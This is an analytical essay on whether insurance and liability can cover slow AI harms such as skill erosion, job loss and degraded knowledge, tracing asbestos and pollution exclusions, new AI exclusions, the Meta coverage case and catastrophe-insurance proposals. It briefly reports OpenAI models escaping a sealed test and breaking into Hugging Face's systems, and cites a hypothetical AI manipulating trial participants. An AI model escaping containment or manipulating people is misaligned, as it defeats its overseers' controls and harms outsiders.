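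Suppose the tool's doses start to damage the lithium patient's kidneys in January 2024, a doctor diagnoses her disease in 2034, and she wins $1 million. The software company had occurrence-based policies for 2024 and 2025 that covered this kind of injury, but every later policy excluded it. Under all sums, either of those two policies could pay the whole $1 million, subject to its limit. Under pro rata allocation over 11 years, they would together pay two elevenths, or $181,818, and the company would owe the other $818,182.

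The company would first have to show that the damage began by 2025. Coverage would also require that no other exclusion in the early policies applied, such as one for professional services.

Old policies are likely to be worth much less for most other slow AI harms. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that until recently insurers handled AI mostly through cyber policies and errors and omissions cover for technology companies. These policies are the most likely to cover purely financial losses, but they are usually claims-made, meaning that they cover only claims made during the policy period. The radiologist who loses a job offer in 2033 would therefore usually be unable to claim under the policy that the developer held in 2027.

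Abraham and Sharkey expect insurers to fill any gap with new products. They point to cyber insurance, which also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their forecast is reasonable for losses that are discovered quickly. Under a claims-made policy, however, protection against slow harm depends on the developer renewing every year until the victims discover their losses, on terms that still cover the original conduct.

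### Lost evidence and vanished defendants

Early research can be misleading when a harm takes years to appear. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in American naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and described the work as relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years to become visible. The researchers acknowledged that steady work in heavy dust would have produced more cases. A short trial of an AI system could likewise give a reassuring result because slow harms had not yet appeared.

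Even when everyone accepts that a product is harmful, basic records may be missing. American death certificates did not list mesothelioma as a cause of death until 1999, 26 years after *Borel*, and no public register records lost professional skills. Asbestos workers' lawyers could at least find evidence from the 1930s of what the manufacturers had known. The equivalent evidence about an AI developer may be in an internal chat system that automatically deletes old messages.

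The defendant may also have disappeared. As the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies less closely connected to asbestos. By 2002 they had sued at least 8,400 organizations in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification, including food and paper. RAND points out that this undermines deterrence, because executives have no reason to change their conduct if they see no link between it and their liability. If a start-up sells an AI system in 2027 and has closed by 2040, lawyers may similarly sue the hospital that bought the system or the company whose model it used.

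Insurance helps only if the insurer also survives. The Home Insurance Company, which had written many old liability policies, entered liquidation in 2003. State guaranty funds pay some claims against failed insurers, but usually only up to a cap.

Liability may also come too late to change the conduct that caused the harm. Forty-Eight Insulations stopped using asbestos in 1970 and Keene stopped making its asbestos insulation in 1972, both before the ruling in *Borel*. By then, courts could only make them pay for past exposure.

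## How insurers excluded gradual pollution and now exclude AI

The general liability wording that made insurers pay for asbestos disease also covered slow pollution, such as solvent seeping from a factory tank into groundwater for years. In the early 1970s, insurers excluded gradual pollution but still covered sudden releases. In the mid-1980s, they excluded nearly all pollution, however fast it happened. The AI exclusions now spreading through American policies resemble the later pollution exclusion because they depend on whether AI was involved, not on how long the harm took.

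### "Sudden and accidental"

Until 1966, standard policies typically covered injury "caused by accident", and insurers could argue that an accident had to happen at a particular moment. The 1966 form instead covered an "occurrence", which included "injurious exposure to conditions". The policyholder must have "neither expected nor intended" the result, so a manufacturer whose tank had leaked unnoticed for six years could now claim.

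Insurers grew more worried about pollution after an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969 and fouled miles of beaches. In 1970 they began adding a pollution exclusion to their policies, and in 1973 they made it part of the standard form. The exclusion applied to harm from the release of chemicals, smoke, waste and other pollutants unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Only the release had to be sudden, so the exclusion did not apply if a tank burst overnight and the solvent then spread through the groundwater for ten years.

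Policyholders and insurers argued for more than twenty years about the word "sudden". Insurers said it meant abrupt. Policyholders pointed to dictionaries that also define it as unexpected, a reading that would restore cover for a slow leak nobody had known about. The Georgia Supreme Court found the word ambiguous and accepted the policyholders' reading in *Claussen v. Aetna* (1989). The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that reading two years later in *Upjohn v. New Hampshire Insurance*, so cover for the same leak could depend on which state's law applied.

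*Morton International v. General Accident* (1993) concerned mercury from a chemical plant that had polluted a New Jersey creek over several decades. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that "sudden" means abrupt, but it refused to enforce the exclusion as written. When the industry sought approval for the wording in 1970, it had told state regulators that the exclusion merely clarified existing cover, and insurers had not cut their premiums to reflect reduced cover. The court held them to what they had told the regulators and limited the exclusion to companies that had intentionally discharged a known pollutant. Morton still lost its claim for the cleanup because the court concluded that the damage had not been accidental.

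Few other states have adopted New Jersey's approach. Still, insurers that now ask regulators to approve AI exclusions have a reason to describe them accurately. If an insurer presents a large cut in cover as a clarification, a policyholder could later quote the filing against the insurer.

### Superfund and the absolute exclusion

In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, after residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned they lived beside a buried chemical dump. The law makes the owners and operators of a polluted site, and companies that sent waste there, pay for its cleanup. Courts interpreted this liability as strict and retroactive, so a company could owe money for waste it had legally dumped in 1955. Where nobody could divide the harm, courts held each company liable for the whole cost. A company that had sent 40 of a dump's 1,000 barrels could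 in principle owe the entire bill if the other contributors had gone bankrupt.

Insurers thus faced claims under policies they had sold decades before the liability existed. Companies searched their archives for policies from the 1950s and 1960s, which had no pollution exclusion. Insurers could change only new policies. In the mid-1980s ISO introduced what lawyers call the absolute pollution exclusion, which dropped the exception for sudden releases and also excluded government-ordered cleanups. A few exceptions survived, such as one for smoke from an accidental fire.

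The table shows how the changes affected a company with a solvent tank at its own factory, assuming the company did not expect the damage.

| Policy | Tank bursts overnight | Tank leaks unnoticed for six years |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, 1966 form | Covered | Covered |
| General liability, 1973 form | Covered | Depends on how the state's courts define "sudden" |
| General liability, 1986 form | Excluded | Excluded |
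| Specialist pollution policy | Covered | Covered, if the claim comes in time |

Insurers probably stopped covering sudden releases because they no longer trusted courts to distinguish them from gradual ones. The broader wording also caused disputes, because it defines a pollutant as any "irritant or contaminant", which describes many household products. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), tenants had fallen ill after breathing carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace. The Illinois Supreme Court limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, so the landlord was covered. A year later, in *Deni Associates v. State Farm*, the Florida Supreme Court read the wording literally and applied the exclusion to ammonia that had spilled from a blueprint machine in an office building.

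### What specialist pollution cover restored

Some insurers had been selling separate policies for gradual pollution since the 1970s, and federal rules increased demand for them. From 1982, operators of hazardous waste landfills had to show that they could pay at least $3 million for each gradual accident, in addition to $1 million for each sudden one. They could use insurance to show this, but insurers did not have to sell it to them. By the mid-1980s most insurers had left the market, and many operators could not find a policy.

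Insurers brought the cover back in the 1990s on stricter terms. A site pollution policy generally pays for both sudden and gradual releases, including the cleanup. It applies only to the sites it names and is usually claims-made. Before selling one, an insurer can examine the site's history and have the soil and groundwater tested. The policy usually excludes contamination the insured company already knows about.

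These policies let companies buy cover for gradual harm again, but they depend on measurement. If a test in 2010 finds clean groundwater and a test in 2016 finds solvent, the insurer and the company both have evidence of when the pollution began. An insurer could in principle set a similar baseline for skill erosion by testing a hospital's radiologists without AI before selling the policy, but it would not know what to sample to measure the quality of a town's news.

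### The AI exclusions

ISO's three exclusions for generative AI have been available since January 2026. They are optional endorsements, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives their scope:

- CG 40 47 amends the general liability policy. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and the separately insured wrongs such as defamation, when any of these arises out of generative AI.
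- CG 40 48 amends the same policy but excludes only those separately insured wrongs, so injury and damage remain covered.
- CG 35 08 amends the policy that businesses buy for their products and completed work. It excludes bodily injury and property damage.

All three exclusions depend on the technology involved, and none has an exception for sudden harm. A policy with CG 40 47 does not cover a clinic patient's allergic reaction minutes after an AI agent's mistake, or kidney damage that develops over ten years because a chatbot kept recommending slightly too much lithium. An exclusion modeled on the 1973 one would have left the allergic reaction covered. The critics who say that AI insurance misses slow harm are right about the result here, but the exclusions take away at least as much from victims of sudden accidents, whose injuries would otherwise have been the most likely to be covered.

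The exclusion forms' definition of generative AI may leave some systems covered. According to Independent Agent, the forms define it as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. A system that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram mainly classifies what is already there. An insurer would argue that the mark is a response, while a policyholder would argue that the system creates nothing. The litigation over "irritant or contaminant" suggests that courts in different states could disagree.

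W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion. According to Independent Agent, it applies whenever anyone uses, deploys or develops AI, or is "alleged" to have done so. It is therefore not limited to generative AI or to the policyholder's own actions. It also excludes claims that a policyholder failed to notice that someone else's material came from AI. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets the insurer refuse cover even if the claimant turns out to be wrong about the AI.

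Berkley designed this exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. Errors and omissions cover is the most likely to pay for purely financial losses, so the exclusion matters more for slow harm than its effect on accidents would suggest. The deskilled radiologist would lose little from ISO's exclusions, because a general liability policy probably would not have covered her claim anyway, but Berkley's exclusion would remove cover that might have paid it.

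Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* explains that insurance cover normally depends on the type of claim, not the technology behind it. A job applicant's discrimination claim falls under the employer's employment practices policy, whether a manager or software rejected her. With a broad AI exclusion, the employer is covered only if a manager rejected her. Fenwick reports that such exclusions are appearing in several types of policy at once, so a company may find that a claim falls outside all of them. Cyber policies have changed least, and some insurers have confirmed that they cover AI-enabled attacks, which are acute incidents rather than gradual harms.

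### From a published form to a policy in use

An exclusion affects a victim only if it is in the policy that would otherwise have paid, and most insurers need a state regulator's approval before adding it. News reports often describe the AI exclusions as if they already applied to most businesses.

| Stage | What has happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | ISO has published wording that insurers may adopt | Three forms, since January |
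| Filed | An insurer has asked a state for permission to use an exclusion | More than 60 insurers |
| Approved | The state has agreed | More than 80% of requests |
| In use | The insurer has sold policies that contain it | Some since January, number unknown |

The figure of 60 comes from CSIS, which names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the insurers that filed. The Information reported the approval rate. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January.

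An insurer may get approval for an exclusion and not use it. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, expects them to spread quickly, but says that an insurer that excludes AI altogether may lose customers to one that charges extra to cover it. She also notes that no leading court case yet shows how judges will interpret the wording. A founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover and benefits if businesses lose their existing cover, forecast that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Some insurers already use AI exclusions in the surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks and generally does not need state approval for its forms.

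Many policyholders may not have noticed the AI exclusions. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, surveyed companies in six countries and found that more than 60% of those with over 50 employees believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Some may discover that they aren't covered only when they make a claim.

### What the Geneva Association's table shows

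A table in the same report covers 14 AI risks, such as defamation, bodily injury and patent infringement, and eight types of business insurance. It rates cover for each combination as available, limited, or excluded unless the customer negotiates an addition. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded, and it calls the table a picture of the industry's retreat from AI.

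The count exaggerates the gaps. An employment practices policy does not pay for patent infringement whether or not AI was involved, and a company that owns a patent policy does not need it to. If exactly one type of policy fully covered each of the 14 risks, a business that bought all eight types would have no gaps, but the table would still have 98 excluded cells, or 88%. Risks that no available policy covers are a more informative measure, and CSIS says there are some. The table is also a poor measure of any retreat by insurers, because the Geneva Association adapted it from an analysis that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its AI exclusions. In the table, general liability and product liability policies still cover bodily injury from AI.

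None of the table's 14 rows concerns lost skills, lost jobs or unreliable public information. The closest rows concern defamation, discrimination and liability for a faulty product. The summary version, Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), does list job displacement among the risks that generative AI creates, but as an operational problem for the employer, alongside a shortage of staff with AI skills. The table lists no insurance for displaced workers, or for employers against those workers' claims.

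### What a policy without the exclusions would pay

If a state banned all AI exclusions, insurers would again have to cover physical injuries like the clinic patient's. Cover for skill loss, job loss and degraded knowledge would improve much less.

If a radiologist sued the developer of her AI system over her lost salary, the relevant insurance would be the developer's errors and omissions policy. A court could well find that carelessly failing to warn her that her unaided skills might fade was the kind of professional mistake such a policy covers. If she sued her hospital instead, its general liability policy would not cover the claim, because the standard form excludes injuries to the policyholder's own employees and leaves those to workers' compensation.

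The translator's former agency may hold employment practices insurance, which covers claims such as discrimination and wrongful dismissal, but replacing her with software is ordinarily neither. If she alleged that the agency had kept younger translators and dismissed her because of her age, the insurer would probably have to pay for the agency's defense even if the allegation proved false. The insurer could then pay $80,000 to the agency's lawyers without paying the translator anything.

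General liability insurance may not cover financial losses even when they result from physical harm. In 2022, Delaware's highest court ruled that Chubb did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties suing to recover what they had spent on the opioid epidemic. The court reasoned that the counties wanted compensation only for economic losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). If a town spent $200,000 on its own news bulletin to correct a chatbot's false reports and sued the developer for the money, the developer would have a weaker claim to coverage than Rite Aid, because the counties' spending was at least connected to people's deaths.

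The town might do slightly better if a chatbot falsely reported that a named council member had taken a bribe. General liability policies cover defamation, but the claim would belong to the council member, not to residents who no longer knew what to believe. The standard form also excludes defamation by companies whose business is publishing, which need a separate media policy.

Specialist AI policies do not fill these gaps the way pollution policies did for gradual leaks. Testudo's policy covers financial loss from "negligent acts, errors, omissions, misstatements, or misrepresentations" in AI output, as well as bodily injury, property damage and defamation. It is claims-made, and at launch the company did not insure AI developers. CSIS reports that such policies have limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The bigger problem for the radiologist and the translator is that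 errors in the output did not cause their losses, since the mammogram system marked the right areas and the language model translated well. A gradual leak is still a malfunction, so an insurer can cover it by dropping the requirement that it be sudden, but much of the slow harm from AI comes from systems that work properly.

### Whether deliberate design can be an accident

A general liability policy without an AI exclusion still covers only accidents. A dispute between Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and its insurers shows how a court may apply that requirement to gradual harm from a product that works as intended. Meta faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims from 43 states, all accusing it of designing its platforms to be addictive. The children's complaints describe addiction, depression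 and self-harm, while the public bodies want to recover what they spent on a youth mental health crisis. Meta asked its insurers, whose policies went back to 2004, to pay for its defense.

In February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court ruled in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that the insurers did not have to defend the lawsuits. Judge Sheldon Rennie applied California law, under which an insurer must defend a lawsuit if there is any possibility that the policy covers it. He first considered whether the complaints described only deliberate conduct. If so, the policies could still cover the harm if some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" had produced it.

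Meta argued that it had never meant to cause the harm. It also pointed out that every group of claimants had accused it of some form of negligence, and argued that accusations of intentional wrongs in the same complaints did not rule out cover. Rennie replied that the conduct itself has to be accidental. In one of the cases he discussed, a property owner had hired contractors to cut down trees on land that she wrongly believed was hers. The cutting was not an accident, because the contractors cut exactly what she told them to cut. If a chainsaw had slipped and damaged the neighbor's fence, that would have been an accident. None of the claimants alleged that Meta had built its recommendation algorithms by mistake.

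Rennie also found no unforeseen event, because children's addiction was a foreseeable result of a design meant to maximize their use of the platforms. Meta blamed harmful posts by other people, but the posts were not an independent cause, since Meta's algorithms were built to deliver such content to users.

Meta's most interesting argument came from the asbestos cases. A California court had ruled in 1996 that harm counted as expected, and so uninsured, only if it was practically certain. A manufacturer's general knowledge that its product might be harmful was not enough. Rennie relied instead on later California decisions, which held that a deliberate act is not an accident merely because the resulting harm was unintended. The difference could be very important for gradual harm, because companies sell products deliberately. If courts applied his reasoning broadly, an asbestos manufacturer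 that had deliberately designed and sold its insulation might also struggle to show an accident.

In March 2026 a jury in one of the underlying cases found Meta negligent, and the company asked Rennie to reconsider his ruling. He refused in May, in the *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be negligent without its conduct being an accident for insurance purposes. The duty to defend also depends on what the complaints allege and what the insurers knew when Meta asked for help, so a later verdict could not change that duty. He entered a final judgment on the point, and Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on June 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

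Lawyers who act for policyholders dislike the decision. One of them, Um, writes on the website of the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) that its approach would undo many earlier rulings that found cover where a company had acted deliberately but had not intended the harm. Nobody disputed that the children's suits alleged bodily injury, which Um sees as some consolation for Meta. A deskilled radiologist could not assume that bodily injury would go undisputed.

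The decision concerns only the duty to defend and leaves open, at least formally, whether the insurers must pay any damages. It comes from a trial court applying one state's law, and many other states would ask whether Meta had expected or intended the harm. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that Google, which faces similar lawsuits, has won the right to argue for its own cover in California instead of in Rennie's court. But insurers will certainly try the argument again. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026), it already comes up often when people sue companies over their products' effects on society. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, reports that insurers in several lines of business are considering whether harm from addictive design can ever be an insurable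 accident.

Rennie's test would exclude more slow AI harms than sudden ones from cover, although it doesn't depend on speed. An AI agent that deletes the wrong line from a medical file resembles the slipping chainsaw. So does a program that recommends slightly too much lithium because of a coding error, and the harm to the patient would probably still be covered even though it takes ten years to develop. The mammogram system, by contrast, weakened the radiologist's skills by doing what it was designed to do, and the translator lost her work for the same reason.

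Errors and omissions policies usually do not require an accident, so a claim for lost salary could avoid that obstacle under one. Under a general liability policy, evidence that helps a claimant against the developer may also help the developer's insurer deny coverage. To prove negligence, the radiologist has to show that the developer should have foreseen that its users' skills would fade. An internal memo predicting this would probably win her the case, but the insurer would cite the same memo to show that her loss was not an accident.

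## What compulsory AI insurance would cover

When insurers refuse to cover a risk, lawmakers can require companies to insure against it anyway. California comes close to such a mandate for one kind of AI. Companies that test self-driving cars on its roads must show, through insurance or a substitute such as a bond, that they can pay $5 million in damages if a car crashes. The 2026 state AI laws and bills that CSIS describes concern audits, verification and incident reports, and none requires insurance. For developers of advanced AI, a mandate is still only a proposal, and its supporters are mostly concerned with disasters.

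### The proposals and the harm each addresses

Trout published the most detailed proposal in December 2025. He would require the few companies that develop the most advanced models to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude. One specialist insurer would provide the cover, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that just moves the risk around within the company.

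An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed a liability rule that such insurance would back. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. They develop the idea of a mutual insurer whose members would have to meet common safety standards, review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. In an opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the same three writers cite as a precedent the fire mutual that Benjamin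 Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and spread methods of fire prevention. But members of a fire mutual learn quickly which precautions work, because they can see which houses survived as soon as a fire is over.

(All three have worked for AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout says he finished his research before joining it.)

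In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil starts with disasters too large for anyone to insure, where even a rich company couldn't pay the damages. He proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Whoever is responsible would pay for those injuries and for the risk of the far larger catastrophe that similar behavior could have caused.

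Weil's method of charging companies for near misses depends on how common near misses are. If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each must cover 1/*n* of the catastrophe's cost. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion per near miss. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could charge in full for a $10 trillion catastrophe, but with only ten, they could charge for at most $100 billion. Weil also proposes that regulators base insurance requirements on the most harm a system is likely to do.

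Weil concedes that liability is poorly suited to "structural harms" and long causal chains. For example, nobody would be entitled to sue over the spread of misinformation, although he doubts that this risk is large. Slow harms also produce few near misses for courts to punish. A small drop in a radiologist's test score may be an early sign of a larger one, but she probably could not sue over it, so a court would have no case in which to award the extra damages.

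Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, modeled on the insurance for nuclear power. CSIS proposes a federal backstop instead of a mandate, with the government paying part of any catastrophic loss too large for private insurers. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, takes car insurance as its model. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes.

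### How nuclear insurance works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers had made clear that they would not cover nuclear plants at any price the operators could afford. The system now has two layers of industry money. Each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must pay a retrospective premium, which is due only after the accident. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion, and the federal government acts as the backstop.

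Suppose an accident costs $3 billion. The damaged plant's insurers pay $500 million, and the operators of about 95 reactors split the other $2.5 billion, paying about $26 million per reactor. So an operator in Arizona loses money if a careless operator in Pennsylvania has an accident. Reddy argues that this gave operators a strong reason to watch each other, and that it was part of why they set up an industry body to oversee safety. The insurance pool also sent engineers to help plants prevent losses.

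The nuclear system allows for delay, since a radiation release takes hours or days but the cancers may appear decades later. After a serious accident, victims can sue within three years of discovering their injury and its cause. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident was known and the defendant was insured, but in 1996 a federal judge ruled against them on causation because they had too little evidence that they had received harmful doses.

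CSIS points out that the comparison between nuclear power and AI is imperfect. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. CSIS still prefers Price-Anderson to the federal terrorism insurance program, which critics describe as a subsidy that encourages carelessness. It cites a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance companies and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the scheme sketched there, private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry-funded pool would hold tens of billions more, and the government would pay only above that.

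CSIS wants the law to say in advance which model failures would qualify for federal money, how large the combined losses must be, and which official would certify them. Otherwise the parties would argue for years over what qualified, as the drug company Merck and its insurers did over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. But precise conditions would also exclude slow harm. If radiologists lost their skills over ten years of relying on a model, no official could certify a failure, because the model would have worked throughout.

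Weil objects to the nuclear model's cap on liability. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but that it gives a company no reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

### Why the authors chose catastrophe

The first of Trout's two questions about any risk is whether something already makes companies careful. When a product injures its own customers or causes small, frequent losses, buyers can go elsewhere, so insurers have less to add. This check is missing when a catastrophe harms outsiders. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage over it. Trout adds that AI developers are racing for market share, that many founders are overconfident, and that a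 company facing ruin may expect a government bailout.

Trout's second question is whether an insurer could reduce the harm. That depends on how well it can observe its customers and whether it has to compete with less demanding insurers. A specialist insurer with no competitors could insist on safety measures without losing business. Trout calls the alternative, a mandate covering many kinds of loss under loose rules, "broad, shallow and permissive".

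On the first question, slow harms have a fairly strong case for coverage. A radiologist cannot see that an AI system is weakening her unaided skills, so she has no reason to choose a different product. The translator is not the developer's customer, and her employer bought the software partly because it could replace her. The market won't protect either of them, so Trout's reason for leaving out routine losses does not apply. The case for leaving out slow harms has to rest on his second question, whether an insurer could do anything about them.

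The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in AI Frontiers that insurers should price AI catastrophes that have not happened yet, as they do for terrorism. His examples include a financial meltdown and an infrastructure collapse. An insurer could just as easily construct a scenario of slow harm, such as one in which the share of cancers that radiologists detect without AI falls by ten percentage points by 2040. But to price a liability policy, it would also have to estimate how many people would sue and win.

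### The lesson of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI safer at all. They say that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attack in more than two decades. Companies did not have to report most incidents, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, such as how a company had configured its encryption, and those that asked harder questions risked losing customers to competitors. Insurers also set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before.

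Insurers also knew little about which precautions worked. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes preferred not to write down what had gone wrong, in case a claimant obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped companies limit their liability without making them much safer, and they expect the same for many AI risks. Self-driving car crashes are an exception because they are visible and frequent.

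CSIS accepts most of this history but draws a different lesson. It argues that cyber insurers failed because they could not check what their customers were doing, so governments should license independent bodies to inspect AI systems. AIUC already requires its customers to pass an audit against its own standard, with tests every quarter. Trout would avoid the competition problem by having only one insurer. These are reasonable replies for catastrophes, although a single insurer could also become complacent.

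Skill erosion is a harder case than cybercrime. Companies usually know when criminals have locked their files and demanded a ransom. When such attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers noticed at once and doubled or tripled many premiums. A hospital whose radiologists are losing their skills may notice nothing, so it has no claim to report. An inspector who checks whether the AI system marks the right areas would also find nothing wrong, and would have to test the radiologists to detect the loss.

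### How much insurance developers can buy

OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is less than the first layer sketched in the AIUC report. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, it warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

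Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own captive insurers.

A legal requirement cannot by itself create the missing insurance capacity. If a law required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered $300 million, developers would have to stop work, form a mutual insurer or persuade the government to share the risk. Trout wants to force them to form a mutual.

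Slow harms could also use up a small coverage limit. If 20,000 professionals each won $15,000 for lost skills, the total would be $300 million. Where one limit covers both sudden and slow harms, accident victims would usually be paid first because they can sue years earlier.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law. The Geneva Association applied the checklist to generative AI in October 2025. It found that the technology fails three criteria under traditional insurance models and that five others are hard to meet.

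The table sets the association's reasons beside the three slow harms, assuming that the insurer would cover the developer's liability for each.

| Criterion | Generative AI in general (Geneva Association) | Skill erosion | Job loss | Degraded knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to tell without systematic testing | No, a predictable result of normal use | No, an employer decides | No separate event |
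| Maximum loss is bearable | **Fails:** one fault can disrupt many services | Possibly, with a cap per person | No, whole occupations may shrink together | Nobody can set a maximum |
| Average loss is reasonable | **Fails:** damage and fines may be high | Yes, if it means retraining and some lost pay | Yes, for each worker | Nobody can measure it |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Little data now, enough expected in a few years | Yes, if employers test staff | Yes for layoffs, no for people never hired | No |
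| Insurer knows what the customer knows | **Fails:** insurers struggle to verify risks | No, unless it sees test results | No, employers know their plans first | No |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | May be too high for small firms | Possibly | Unlikely | Nobody can calculate one |
| Limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones | Probably | Too low to matter | No basis for one |
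| Consistent with public policy | Ethical concerns about harmful content | Yes | Disputed, since it taxes useful change | Conflicts with free speech |
| Legally permissible | Law still changing | Unclear whether the loss is an injury | Yes, but developers rarely owe anything | Yes, but there is rarely a claimant |

The Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective, and the others are at least as subjective, but the three slow harms clearly differ. Skill erosion might rate better than generative AI in general on average loss. CSIS notes that the same basic failure, an AI system producing false content, has cost companies from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion, so an insurer has no typical claim to work from. The cost of retraining a radiologist varies far less. The most serious problem with insuring skill erosion is randomness, because an insurer can't spread the cost of a loss that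 happens to almost every customer. If only some radiologists lose skill, and nobody can predict which ones, the risk is closer to an ordinary one.

If workers lost their jobs to AI, an insurer could calculate each worker's loss from her pay, but the losses would happen at once and would often be caused deliberately. Degraded knowledge meets almost none of the conditions for insurance because nobody can measure it.

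*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes focusing AI insurance more on single events by insuring one monitored task at a time. Software reads the log of what an AI agent did for a customer and estimates the loss from the value of the assets the agent touched and whether the action can be undone. In a simulated set of customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under the paper's formula, an action that only reads data cannot produce a claimable loss, however often the agent repeats it. That rule suits harms such as deleted databases, but the method would miss how a system that marks mammograms affects the radiologist, because the system changes nothing in the hospital's files.

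### Why delay weakens an insurer's influence

A car insurer can charge careless drivers more because it learns within a year or two which drivers crash. If a claim takes 25 years to arrive, the insurer cannot use it to set a premium while the conduct continues. By the time the premium rises, the company may have replaced the product many times, and the managers who approved it and the underwriter who priced the risk will probably have retired.

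Suppose a company releases a product in 2027 that will cost it $100 million in damages in 2052. A company that discounts future costs at 5% a year values that payment today at

*$100 million / 1.05²⁵ = $29.5 million*

If the company has a 50% chance of still existing in 2052, the expected cost falls to about $14.8 million. If it buys claims-made insurance, the damages add nothing to its premium for 2027, because the claims will come decades later.

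The next table shows how the numbers change with the delay, assuming the same yearly chance of survival throughout.

| Years until payment | Value today at 5% | Chance the company survives | Expected cost today | Share of this year's claims-made premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 100% | $100 million | Full expected cost |
| 10 | $61.4 million | 76% | $46.5 million | None |
| 25 | $29.5 million | 50% | $14.8 million | None |
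| 40 | $14.2 million | 33% | $4.7 million | None |

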